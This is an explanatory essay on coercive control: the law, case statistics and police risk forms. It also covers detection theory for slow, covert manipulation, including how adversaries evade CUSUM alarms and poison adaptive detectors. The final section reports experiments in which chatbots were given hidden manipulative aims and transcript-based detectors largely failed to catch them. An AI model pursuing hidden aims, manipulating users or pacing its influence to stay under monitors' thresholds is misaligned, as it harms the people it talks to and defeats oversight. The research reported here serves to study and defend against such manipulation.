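The accused must have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect, or a reasonable person with the same information would have known. The prosecutor therefore doesn't have to prove a plan. Someone who controls a partner out of habit or jealousy can commit the offence without the hidden aim that many definitions of manipulation require.

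The accused has a defence if they believed they were acting in the other person's best interests and their behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. A husband who manages the money of a wife with dementia might rely on it. Once there is enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence is not available for behaviour that makes the victim fear violence.

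### Scotland, New South Wales and Queensland

Scotland's Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018 puts less weight on how the victim reacted. The prosecutor must show that the accused engaged in a course of abusive behaviour on at least two occasions and that a reasonable person would think it likely to cause physical or psychological harm, but does not have to prove that harm occurred. In principle, the offence can therefore apply when the victim sees nothing wrong, although the police may never hear of the case without the victim's help.

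The two Australian offences also depend on the conduct's likely effects, but prosecutors must prove that the accused intended to coerce or control. The intent requirement protects people who are merely thoughtless, but it lets some abusers claim that they were only worried or jealous.

| | England and Wales | Scotland | New South Wales | Queensland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | December 2015 | April 2019 | July 2024 | May 2025 |
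| Relationships | Partners, ex-partners, relatives, co-parents | Partners and ex-partners | Partners and ex-partners | Partners, ex-partners, relatives, informal carers |
| State of mind | Knew, or ought to have known, of the serious effect | Intended harm or was reckless | Intended to coerce or control | Intended to coerce or control |
| Effect on the victim | Actual fear, or distress that disrupts daily life | Harm likely | Fear of violence, or serious impact on daily life, likely | Harm likely |
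| Longest sentence | 5 years | 14 years | 7 years | 14 years |

### What has happened to reported cases

Police in England and Wales recorded 24,856 coercive control offences in the year to March 2020 (excluding Greater Manchester) and 49,557 in the year to March 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The ONS suggests that officers have become better at recognising the offence, so the rise does not show that coercive control has become more common. Charges have risen faster, from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024, with another 3,149 in the first half of 2025, according to the Crown Prosecution Service.

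In *Domestic Abuse*, a ministerial answer to Parliament, Rigby (2025) reports that 5,254 coercive control cases reached a first court hearing in 2024-25, or about 11 for every 100 offences the police recorded that year. That rate seems low, but it is no lower than the rate for domestic abuse as a whole. Hardcastle and Atkinson cite figures that give 9 first hearings for every 100 recorded coercive control offences in the year to March 2024. For all domestic abuse, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner gives 49,046 suspects charged and 851,062 crimes, or about 6 per 100. The comparison is rough, because it sets hearings against suspects charged, and because prosecutors may add a coercive control charge to an assault case that would have gone to court anyway.

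Hardcastle and Atkinson cite 745 convictions, but for a different period from the hearings, so dividing convictions by hearings would not give a conviction rate. The latest official release, ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026), reports 44,688 convictions from 61,104 domestic abuse prosecutions in the year to March 2026, but gives no separate figure for coercive control.

West Midlands Police (2026) recorded 4,316 coercive control offences in 2025 and brought 191 charges, though some of those investigations may still have been open. Devon and Cornwall Police (2026) recorded 875 cases between 2020 and 2023 in which the victim supported action but the evidence fell short, compared with 96 charges. Cases therefore don't fail only because frightened victims withdraw. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* had already found that 85 per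 cent of cases in 2018/19 were closed because of evidential difficulties.

New South Wales has had far fewer cases. The *Coercive Control Monitoring Report December 2025*, from the state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR, records 473 incidents and 22 charges in the first eighteen months. Courts had finished with five of the charges. Prosecutors had withdrawn four of these, and the defendant in the fifth had pleaded guilty and received a sentence served in the community.

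New South Wales brought nine charges in the first year of its coercive control law. SBS's *Why landmark coercive control laws have only led to a handful of charges* quotes advocates who blame an "incredibly high" legal threshold. The law also applies only to conduct after it came into force, so police had to wait for a new course of conduct to build up. England and Wales also started slowly, with 198 charges in 2016, but adjusted for its population, about seven times larger, that is still equivalent to about 28 a year in New South Wales. In December 2024, the state's Implementation and Evaluation Taskforce (2024) found no major problems and asked for more public education, but the law had been in force for only five months.

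The most encouraging figure from New South Wales is that 41 per cent of the recorded coercive control incidents involved no other type of offence. BOCSAR counts a whole course of conduct as one incident, so these are nearly 200 patterns of abuse for which police might previously have had no crime to record. In 47 per cent of cases, police had a record of earlier domestic violence against the victim, which an officer could have compared with the latest report.

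The Scottish totals are a weaker measure of the pattern offence because they also include ordinary assaults and threats. Scottish Legal News' *Crown Office affirms commitment to tackling coercive and controlling behaviour* reports 30,100 domestic abuse charges in 2023-24, 93 per cent of which proceeded to court.

These numbers also do not show whether the laws deter abuse. In the crime survey for England and Wales, the share of people who had experienced domestic abuse in the past year rose from 7.8 to 9.6 per cent in the year to March 2026. ONS thinks some of the increase is real, but the survey cannot measure the coercive control offence separately, and nobody knows what would have happened without the law.

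### Asking how often

Officers also have to decide at the scene how much danger someone is in. Since 2009 most forces in England and Wales have used the DASH form, a checklist of mainly yes-or-no questions, to help grade the risk as standard, medium or high. One question is whether the abuser tries to control everything the victim does. A woman whose partner once sulked about a party and a woman who needs permission to leave the house might both answer yes.

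DASH has been a poor predictor of later violence. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) checked officers' gradings against later violence and found them less accurate than predictions based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. Statistical models using the answers on the form did better, and models using two years of criminal records did better still. Adding the DASH answers to a model that already had those records improved it very little.

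A criminal record is a list of separate incidents. Its success as a predictor suggests that incidents are informative when somebody reads them together, which fits Stark's argument. But the researchers were predicting violence. A man who controls his partner for years without an arrest would have a clean record, and their model might well rate him as safe.

The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for the police, developed a replacement risk assessment form called DARA for officers who answer emergency calls. Officers using it ask how often various kinds of behaviour occur, which helps them distinguish occasional sulking from rules imposed every day. Wire and Myhill (2018) evaluated an early version in *Piloting a new approach to domestic abuse frontline risk assessment* and found that victims disclosed more controlling behaviour. This is useful for an offence that depends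 on a pattern, but it does not prove that DARA predicts further abuse more accurately. To test that, researchers would need to assign the two forms at random and follow the victims for a year or more.

DARA also has the weakness that a victim can only report how often something happens if she notices it and feels free to say so. A victim whose preferences have changed may not notice it, and one who is suppressing her preferences may not feel free to report it. Maggie thought her boyfriend was looking out for her, so she might have answered "never" if asked how often he controlled her, but she could have answered differently if asked how often he went through her phone.

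### Eight stages before a killing

In *Intimate Partner Femicide* (2020), the criminologist Jane Monckton Smith used 372 killings in the United Kingdom to describe eight stages leading to a killing. The killer has a history of abuse or stalking, and the new relationship quickly becomes serious. His control then dominates the relationship until something threatens that control, most often a separation. He escalates, for example by stalking her or threatening suicide, then decides to kill, makes plans and carries them out.

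The stages are useful because they draw attention to events that a count of injuries would miss. The most dangerous period may begin when a woman leaves, though an officer may think she is safer because the couple no longer live together. Friends and police can also ask about events before the latest incident, such as how the man's previous relationship ended.

However, Monckton Smith looked back only at cases that ended in death, so her study cannot show how many couples go through the early stages without a killing. Hindsight bias may also have made those stages easier to find. The ONS counts 352 domestic homicides over three years, or about 117 a year. Even if police had recorded a coercive control offence before every one of them, there would still have been more than 400 recorded offences for each death. To estimate the danger at each stage, researchers would have to follow a large group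 of couples, including those whose relationships improved or ended peacefully.

### Objections to judging the pattern

Critics say the offence is too vague for people to know when they are breaking the law. In guidance quoted by Hardcastle and Atkinson, prosecutors accept that there may be confusion about where the "appropriate" dynamic of a relationship ends. A complete list of forbidden acts would not help much, because abusers tailor their behaviour to the victim, and a gesture that terrifies her may mean nothing to anyone else.

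The College of Policing suggests checking whether one partner's decisions have become rules with consequences for breaking them. A man who always picks the restaurant may just be bossy, but if he takes away his partner's car keys for a week because she picked one, he is enforcing a rule. This test gives officers something definite to ask about, and together with the serious-effect requirement it answers much of the objection. Some cases are still hard to judge, especially when the punishment is only silence or disappointment.

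Proof is a problem for both the defence and the prosecution. A person under arrest may meet a solicitor an hour before the interview, and Hardcastle and Atkinson doubt that anyone could then give a balanced account of a whole relationship. The prosecutor needs evidence of things that often happened in private. Some of it exists outside the victim's memory, because harassment, monitoring, tracking and financial abuse can leave traces in phones and bank accounts. More than half of the New South Wales incidents involved harassment, monitoring or tracking, and 52 per cent involved financial abuse. The CPS says it encourages prosecutions that don't rely solely on the victim's testimony.

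A more troubling objection is that abusers can turn the law on their victims. A woman who hides money so that she can leave, or refuses to say where she has been, may look controlling if an officer hears only her partner's complaints. *The Criminalization of Coercive Control in Canada*, a July 2026 paper, examines whether a new offence there would reproduce the "ideal victim" trap, in which the law protects people who seem blameless and passive and fails those who fight back. The natural reply is that officers should find out who is afraid of whom and what each partner could safely refuse. In New South Wales, 94 per cent of recorded victims were women, which suggests that police there are not routinely mistaking abused women for abusers, though it doesn't rule out individual mistakes.

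Victims can also face prosecution for what their abusers made them do. Norris (2026), in *They were victims of domestic abuse. They ended up under arrest*, reports that British police have arrested hundreds of victims for crimes committed under coercion or duress. According to the Centre for Women's Justice (2025), a legal charity, nearly 70 per cent of women in prison or under probation supervision in England and Wales are known to be victims of domestic abuse. The charity says that many of these women's offences are directly linked to the abuse, but the figure does not show how many.

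The charity wants Parliament to create an effective defence for coerced offending. The existing defence of duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury that the person could not reasonably have escaped. A woman who hid drugs because her partner held a knife to her might meet that test. If he had instead controlled her for years through rules and punishments, he might only need to hand her the bag, and she would have no single threat to describe to the court. An English court can convict him for the whole pattern of conduct, but her defence still depends largely on what happened around the time of her offence.

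## What a detector can guarantee against someone who knows its threshold

An alarm can add up changes that are each too small to trigger it, much as a court judging a pattern of conduct adds up acts that are each too small to punish. This makes it possible to prove how far a manipulator could move someone before the alarm rings. Engineers who protect computer networks, factories and waterworks have worked out most of these proofs, and they usually assume that the opponent knows how the alarm works. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) justifies this assumption with Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, that a security tool must not depend on keeping its workings secret. A limit that holds against an opponent who calculates will also hold against controlling partners, few of whom calculate anything.

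### Limits without noise

Suppose first that the woman who rates her trust in her family each month makes no random errors, and that her trust would stay the same if nobody interfered. A step detector with threshold h lets her rating move by up to n × h points in n readings. With a threshold of 10 points, her rating could cross the whole scale in ten months. A fixed-baseline alarm with threshold H allows a displacement of at most H points, however long the manipulator takes.

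The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, lies between the two. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and follows this rule:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + d_t − k)

Here d_t is the drop in the rating since the last reading, and k is an allowance that the detector subtracts each time. The alarm rings when the running total S rises above a threshold τ. The detector resets S to zero whenever it would go negative. Otherwise, years of steady ratings would push S below zero, and a later decline would have to bring it back up before the alarm could ring.

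With an allowance k of 1 point and a threshold τ of 10, if the woman's rating falls by 2 points a month, the total grows by 1 a month and passes the threshold in month 11, when she has lost 22 points. The total is always at least the sum of all the drops minus the sum of all the allowances. So if the alarm has not gone off after n readings, her rating has fallen by at most k × n + τ points, or 40 points over thirty months. A steady loss of 1 point a month would never set off the alarm.

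In the long run, a CUSUM limits only the rate of change. The same is true of the step detector, which permits 10 points a month indefinitely, and the twelve-month moving baseline with a 20-point threshold, which permits about 3 points a month. Only the fixed baseline limits the total change. If ratings were exact and people never changed on their own, there would be no reason to use any other detector.

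### What noise allows

Suppose now that someone reads the rating every week, and that it changes at random between readings. These weekly changes accumulate, and they have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ points. A manipulator adds a steady drift of μ points a week. The defender chooses γ, the mean time between false alarms.

The best CUSUM for catching a known drift of μ has an allowance of half that drift. Its threshold τ is ν × σ²/μ, where ν measures how much evidence the detector requires before it rings. If the detector watches continuously, two exact formulas describe it:

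γ = (2σ²/μ²)(e^ν − ν − 1)

average delay = (2σ²/μ²)(e^(−ν) + ν − 1)

The defender picks γ, solves the first formula for ν, and puts the result into the second. For example, let σ be 1 point, γ be 1,000 weeks (about 19 years) and μ be 0.1 points a week. The first formula then gives e^ν − ν − 1 = 5, so ν is about 2.09. The second gives an average delay of 243 weeks, by which time the manipulator has moved the rating by about 24 points. The table gives the results for four drifts, each with a CUSUM tuned to it.

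| Drift (points a week) | Average delay (weeks) | Average displacement at the alarm (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 83 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24 |
| 0.01 | 818 | 8 |

A moderately slow drift does the most damage, because a fast one soon stands out from the noise. A very slow drift can go unnoticed for years, but the alarm eventually rings by chance before preferences have moved far. At 0.01 points a week, the alarm rings after 818 weeks on average, compared with 1,000 weeks when nobody is interfering, so an alarm is very weak evidence of manipulation this slow.

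The worst case over all drifts is about 0.77 × σ × √γ. In this example it is just over 24 points, at a drift of about 0.104 points a week. Because of the square root, halving the worst case requires four times as many false alarms. If the defender accepts one false alarm a year instead of one in 19 years, the worst case falls to about 5.5 points. That tradeoff may be worthwhile if each alarm leads only to a friendly phone call, like the one the Bielefeld clinic makes after a sudden gain, but not if it leads to a police visit.

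These figures assume that the defender has tuned the detector to the right drift, which a manipulator won't reveal. A CUSUM tuned to 1 point a week, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 437 weeks to catch a drift of 0.1 points a week, and the rating would have moved 44 points by then. Tuning for the slow drift is safer. A CUSUM tuned to 0.1 points a week lets a drift of 1 point a week move the rating about 21 points before catching it, twice the displacement in the table, but it limits the displacement to 24 points or less for all four drifts. A defender who doesn't know what pace to expect should therefore tune the detector to the pace that would do the most damage.

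### The covert-adversary theorems

*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses the two formulas to study an opponent who knows γ and chooses the drift accordingly. In classical theory the drift is fixed and the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so a defender can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. Against a drift of 1 point a week, raising γ from 1,000 to 10,000 weeks lengthens the delay from about 10 weeks to 15.

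An informed opponent can respond to a higher γ by slowing down. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the detection delay depends on how the product γμ² behaves as γ increases, taking σ as 1. If the product grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) × log(γμ²), close to the classical result. If it approaches a positive number, the delay becomes a fixed fraction of γ. If it shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself, and the detector does no better than chance. Ramtin and colleagues call the opponent covert in the last two cases, where the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms.

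In the example, if the defender makes false alarms rarer by raising γ tenfold, the opponent can cut the drift from 0.1 to about 0.03 points a week. The delay then rises tenfold, from 243 to about 2,430 weeks, and the displacement rises from 24 to 77 points.

The theorem also limits how much damage the opponent can do. Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the average displacement when the alarm rings, which is the drift multiplied by the average delay. They show that damage can grow no faster than √γ, and that it grows that fast when the drift shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ. For a drift of exactly 1/√γ, their formula gives damage of 0.563 × √γ, or about 18 points in the example. The figure of 0.77 is higher because it comes from the most damaging drift, which is about 3.3 times as fast.

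Nobody watches a person continuously, and for weekly readings the two formulas are only approximate. They ignore overshoot, the small amount by which the running total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the formulas become exact in the limit if the overshoot shrinks to nothing as the manipulated readings come to resemble normal ones. It also shows that this happens when readings follow a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The results for continuous watching carry over, so a covert opponent can make the delay grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm, and the total shift in the mean is at most of order √γ.

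The 2026 paper also covers an opponent who makes normally distributed readings more variable without changing their average. The same kind of limit applies, so a detector that watches only for a change in the average would miss interference that the theory covers. For example, a partner who alternates between affection and coldness might make a woman's opinion of her family swing more widely from week to week.

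A better detector would not remove these limits. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, for a known drift, a CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any detector with the same mean time between false alarms. The worst case is a drift that begins when the running total is at zero. The limits therefore come from the ratings, which do not contain enough information to separate a slow push from natural wandering. To do better, a defender needs other evidence, such as what the manipulator said.

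Both papers assume that the opponent chooses one drift and keeps to it. An opponent who could see the running total might drift faster whenever it was low. The limit of k × n + τ would still apply, because it follows from the arithmetic of the running total, whatever the opponent knows. It is a weaker limit, since it grows with every reading.

### Wandering and stable preferences

The worst case of 0.77 × σ × √γ depends on the assumption that natural changes last, so that a person's rating has no tendency to return to a usual level. After 1,000 weeks without manipulation, the rating has typically drifted about 32 points from where it started, and a manipulator can hide a 24-point shift in that drift.

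A fixed baseline helps little here. If the rating moves randomly by 1 point a week, an alarm set to trigger H points from the baseline in either direction will trigger by chance after about H² weeks. To keep false alarms 1,000 weeks apart, the defender must set H at about 32 points, which is looser than the CUSUM's limit of 24.

The result is very different if preferences hover around a stable level. Suppose the woman's true level of trust stays at 80 and each weekly rating differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An alarm that rings when her rating falls 12.4 points below the baseline will ring by chance about once in 1,000 weeks. A manipulator who lowers her true level by 6 points and stops there will set it off after about 18 weeks on average. If he lowers it by only 4 points, the alarm takes about 55 weeks. Lowering her trust slowly no longer protects him,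 because the alarm can ring in any week that she remains at the lower level.

A CUSUM does better still if it adds up distances below the fixed baseline instead of changes since the last reading. This keeps the fixed baseline's limit on total change while also accumulating weak signals. The earlier formulas apply, with σ as the error in each rating and μ as the distance below the baseline. A lasting drop of 4 points then takes about 10 weeks to detect. A lasting drop of 1 point takes about 83 weeks, compared with more than 400 for the simple threshold alarm.

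The Dutch and American surveys suggest that adults' preferences are generally stable rather than wandering, but they do not show that one person's trust in her family returns to a particular level.

Many real preferences probably combine the two patterns, with large temporary swings around a level that itself moves slowly. How far the level wanders then matters more than the size of the swings. If it wanders by 0.2 points a week, gradual manipulation could displace it by about 5 points before the alarm, even if the detector measured the level without error. Errors in the ratings would raise that figure. Estimating how far the level wanders requires a long record from before the manipulation began, which families rarely have.

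### Detectors with and without memory

A CUSUM uses earlier readings as well as the latest one, while the simplest alarms test each reading alone. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) measures how much the earlier readings help in a factory. A computer predicts the sensor readings, and the detector squares the differences between prediction and measurement and adds them into one score. The simpler alarm, a chi-squared test, rings when the latest score is too high, while the CUSUM adds up the excess over time.

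Murguia and Ruths consider an attacker who knows the whole system, can alter every sensor and tries never to set off an alarm. For each detector, they calculate an upper limit on the error this attacker can cause in the computer's estimate of the factory's state. In the long run, this limit is √(α/b) times as large for the memoryless test as for the CUSUM, where α is the memoryless test's threshold and b is the CUSUM's allowance.

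Murguia and Ruths write that, with two sensors and false alarms on 1 to 10 per cent of readings, the memoryless limit is at least twice the CUSUM's. Their formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent and 2.1 at 1 per cent, and the ratio is at least 2 only when the rate is below about 2 per cent. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, the ratio was only 1.28, partly because they set the CUSUM's allowance at twice its minimum. With an allowance near the minimum, it would have been about 1.8.

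A detector can also remember a fixed number of recent readings. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, compare such a detector with the memoryless test and the CUSUM on a similar reactor, with false alarms on 5 per cent of readings. Their thresholds imply that an attacker could cause about 61 per cent more error under the memoryless test than under the CUSUM. The excess falls to about 32 per cent if the detector adds up the last 4 readings, and to about 9 per cent if it adds up the last 50. At least in this setting, a limited record provides most of the benefit of memory.

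These limits hold for a process that settles after a disturbance, as a preference with a stable level does. If the process doesn't settle, undetected errors can grow without bound whichever detector the factory uses. The ratios also leave out an advantage of detectors with memory, such as the CUSUM. To stay just below a CUSUM's threshold, the attacker has to know its running total as well as its settings, and the factory doesn't send that total over the network. Murguia and Ruths assume the attacker knows it anyway, so that their limits cover the worst case.

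### Baselines that learn from recent data

A fixed baseline goes out of date, so many detectors retrain on recent data. They may then treat any recent data that raised no alarm as normal, so slow contamination can shift the baseline.

Kloft and Laskov study this risk in a simple detector that averages past data and flags any new point more than a set distance, called the radius, from that average. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 data points and all the new ones come from the manipulator. If the detector keeps all its data, moving the average by three radii takes at least 19,000 new points, because each one shifts the average less than the one before. If the detector keeps only 1,000 points at a time, 3,000 new ones are enough.

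A detector that keeps all its past data is safer because it adapts slowly, but this also makes it slow to follow legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the purpose of a detector that learns. They suggest a large fixed memory as a compromise, since doubling its size halves the speed of contamination.

Limiting the manipulator's share of the new data gives a much stronger guarantee. If that share is s, the expected shift never exceeds s/(1 − s) radii, however long the manipulation lasts. A manipulator who supplies 5 per cent of the data can shift the average by about 0.05 radii, while one who supplies half can shift it by a whole radius. This limit assumes that the detector keeps accepting all the honest data. As the average moves, some honest points may start to look abnormal, which would raise the manipulator's share of the accepted data. Kloft and Laskov therefore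 have the detector stop learning and return to a saved safe state if false alarms become too frequent. With a 5 per cent share and a ceiling of 1 per cent on false alarms, the limit rises only to about 0.06 radii.

The first defence fails when applied to one person's ratings, because the woman's partner may influence every rating she gives. In that case his share is 100 per cent and the limit is infinite. Limiting his share requires a baseline that also draws on people he does not influence, such as her sister, a colleague and a doctor. Isolating her from them therefore weakens the detector. If the partner came to influence 80 per cent of the reports, the limit would rise to four radii.

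Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate a proven upper limit on the average harm that an opponent can do by watching a system learn and adjusting to it. They assume the opponent sees everything the system has learned and supplies a fixed fraction of the system's data. Their defences are to add random noise to the learning process or to use regularisation, which pulls the system's estimate back towards a fixed point.

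Regularisation works rather like a weak fixed baseline. In a simple version with a strength of 0.25, false data that would have moved the estimate by 10 points moves it by only 8, but so does a true change of 10 points. Bose and colleagues choose the strength by weighing accuracy on honest data against the ceiling on harm, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up. So far they have made the calculation practical for estimating an average and for simple two-way classification, which are both much simpler than modelling a person's values.

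Tests on industrial equipment show that contamination can also be harder than the theory suggests. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) trained neural-network detectors on records from a small water-treatment plant and tried to make them accept ten known attacks. The full-sized attacks were too large to disguise, so they also tried milder versions, four of which initially got through. Adding two related sensors stopped three of these, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth, which had been small enough to pass without any contamination.

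The related sensors help because physics links their readings. A falsely low water level, for example, is hard to reconcile with an accurate record of the water flowing into the tank. The result is encouraging, but the failure of two search methods on one set of data doesn't prove that every method would fail. Indeed, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, report effective contamination of such detectors on both artificial and real data, and discuss ways to reduce it.

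### Why the guarantees weaken for people

A person has more preferences than anyone could ask about, whereas a water tank has only a few quantities worth measuring. A manipulator may change a preference that nobody is measuring, and measuring more of them makes each alarm less sensitive. Suppose a detector follows 20 attitudes that wander independently by 1 point a week, and the defender still wants only one false alarm in 1,000 weeks overall. Each attitude's alarm can then go off falsely only about once in 20,000 weeks. This raises the worst case for a single attitude from 24 points to about 109, more than the whole scale.

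Extra dimensions can also make contamination easier. In simulations, Kloft and Laskov tested a detector that replaces the old data point most similar to each new one, a rule meant to preserve variety. Contamination was about as slow as with full memory when there were few dimensions, but with many dimensions it was faster than under the simplest rule for a fixed-size memory.

Sensors in a factory may report every second, whereas a questionnaire might come once a year. If preferences wander, infrequent readings hinder the detection of a slow drift less than one might expect, because the drift and the wandering both accumulate between readings. Infrequent readings matter much more when preferences are stable, because the detector needs many readings to average out the errors. The CUSUM that detects a lasting drop of 4 points in about 10 weeks would need roughly three years with yearly readings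 and the same rate of false alarms.

The hardest problem is that the person under influence also supplies the readings. An engineer who distrusts a sensor can replace it or have someone check the tank, but nobody can inspect the woman's trust directly. If her partner reads her answers, he can make sure she keeps writing 80, and a fixed baseline then guarantees only that her answers have not changed. Even an honest rating can mislead if her standard of comparison has changed. If she comes to believe that no family can be trusted, she may still give hers 70 because it seems no worse than the others.

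Other records could help in the same way as the related sensors in the water plant. Her sister could report how often they speak, and her calendar would show how often she visits. The partner would have to influence all these records to keep them consistent with a false rating. But the links between these records and her rating are much looser than those between flow and water level. A new job in another city would cut her visits without changing her trust, so a mismatch is a reason to ask her about it in private, not proof that someone has interfered.

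## Chatbots: hidden aims in one conversation and drift over many

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a complete written record of what the chatbot told someone. Families and courts hardly ever have such a record of what a controlling partner said. The text can be searched for manipulation, but recent experiments suggest that it is a poor indicator of how far people's beliefs move, and the largest of these experiments lasted only one sitting.

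### Conversations with a hidden aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain for an experiment called PUPPET. Each participant picked an everyday question to put to a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. Participants rated the statement again after 5 to 10 exchanges with the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The session took about 20 minutes.

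The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden aim and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In two of these the aim was harmful, such as promoting risky investments, and in the other two it was supposed to benefit the user. One version of each kind also drew on a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances. The last two versions had no hidden aim.

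Ratings changed by 15.7 points on average. This figure counts movement in either direction, including random error, and covers people whose chatbot had no hidden aim, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation. The effect size that Shen and colleagues report implies a net change of about 3 points once rises and falls cancel out, although this estimate mixes chatbots with opposing aims. The direction of the changes is better evidence of an effect, because participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

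A hidden aim may matter more than the tactics used to pursue it. Shen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), in which people shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions after talking to a chatbot with a hidden objective. A chatbot given only the objective was nearly as effective as one also given explicit psychological strategies. Such manipulation can be hard to detect in transcripts, because a chatbot can serve its aim by mentioning some things and omitting others, without writing a sentence that looks manipulative.

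Google DeepMind obtained similar results on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Their chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3 Pro, tried to change people's views on a public policy, on how to divide money between two investment funds, or on which of two food supplements to take. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. They gave another version a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent facts. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to a chatbot. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment to support a campaign.

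In the policy studies, an AI judge found manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 30.3 per cent of replies from the chatbot instructed to manipulate and 8.8 per cent of replies from the other. Both chatbots changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition. The two chatbots' effects did not differ significantly, despite the difference in manipulative cues.

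Manipulative tactics did sometimes help in the other studies. In finance, the chatbot told to manipulate was better at strengthening views that people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake money. In health, it reversed more people's views than the other chatbot or the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy studies, so the finance and health results show the effect of the instructions but not of the number of cues.

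### Manipulative wording and belief change

Shen and colleagues tested more directly whether manipulative text goes with larger changes in belief. They took prompts from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, ran them on all 1,035 conversations, and compared the scores with how far each person's belief rating had moved. All but one of the correlations were practically zero, between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception, an overall rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in belief change.

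The measurements may explain part of this failure. Shen and colleagues counted every movement in a rating, including random ones and ones away from the chatbot's aim, and no reading of the text could have predicted the random ones. The labels for tactics are also unreliable, since two trained annotators chose the same label for only 55 per cent of the 98 turns they both read. Noise in both the ratings and the labels could hide a real but modest relationship. Still, a company that used these detectors to find the conversations that most affected users would do little better than picking at random.

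In the DeepMind studies, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with what participants did afterwards. These are only correlations. Appeals to guilt may not have made persuasion fail, for example, because a chatbot may resort to guilt when somebody is already resisting.

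Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change itself. Four models received each conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding the participant's age, income, personality and values helped one model slightly and made little difference for the other three.

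These correlations make the forecasts look more useful than they were. Predicting no change for anybody would have given an average error of 15.7 points. The best model, GPT-4o, was off by 14.3 points, and without the personal profiles the other three were off by 15.6 to 16.6. The first rating alone is also quite informative, because someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to go up. All four models are well behind those available at the end of 2026, which may forecast better.

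### Disclosing tactics during the conversation

If people knew which tactics a chatbot was using, they might be able to protect themselves. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people each send 7 to 10 messages to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For 238 of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked every reply that used a tactic. Participants could open a tagged reply to see the relevant wording, how it might be influencing them and which hidden aim it served. A summary counted the tactics across the whole conversation.

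Agreement with the belief the chatbot promoted rose by 15.3 points among people without the disclosures and by 3.3 points among people with them. This is a large difference, and random assignment makes it a fair comparison. But the 15.3-point rise is not good evidence of the typical effect of manipulative chatbots, because Smith and colleagues used the eight statements that had moved people most in PUPPET and offered each participant topics on which they had low belief and confidence. Unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again, so some of the increase in both groups may not have been due to the chatbot.

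The disclosures did not make most users critical of the chatbot. People in this group sent 1,927 messages, including those before the first notice. About 40 per cent of the messages showed no resistance, 28 per cent disputed the content of the advice, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives. Participants who received the disclosures trusted the chatbot's intentions much less than the others did, but differed less from them in whether they planned to follow its advice.

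The summary resembles the running count in Reeck and Ariely's cheating experiment, which made the pattern in a series of trivial choices visible. But Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags and the summary together, so nobody knows which of them produced the effect. This matters for slow manipulation because a tag on a single reply doesn't help if each reply is harmless, whereas a summary could still show where the replies are leading.

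A bigger obstacle is that a real manipulator would not reveal its tactics. In the experiment, the researchers made the chatbot choose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them reached only moderate agreement, with kappa scores of 0.35 to 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). An AI classifier scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against their labels. The experiment therefore shows that accurate disclosure can protect people, but it does not show that anyone can yet provide such disclosure when the chatbot hides its tactics.

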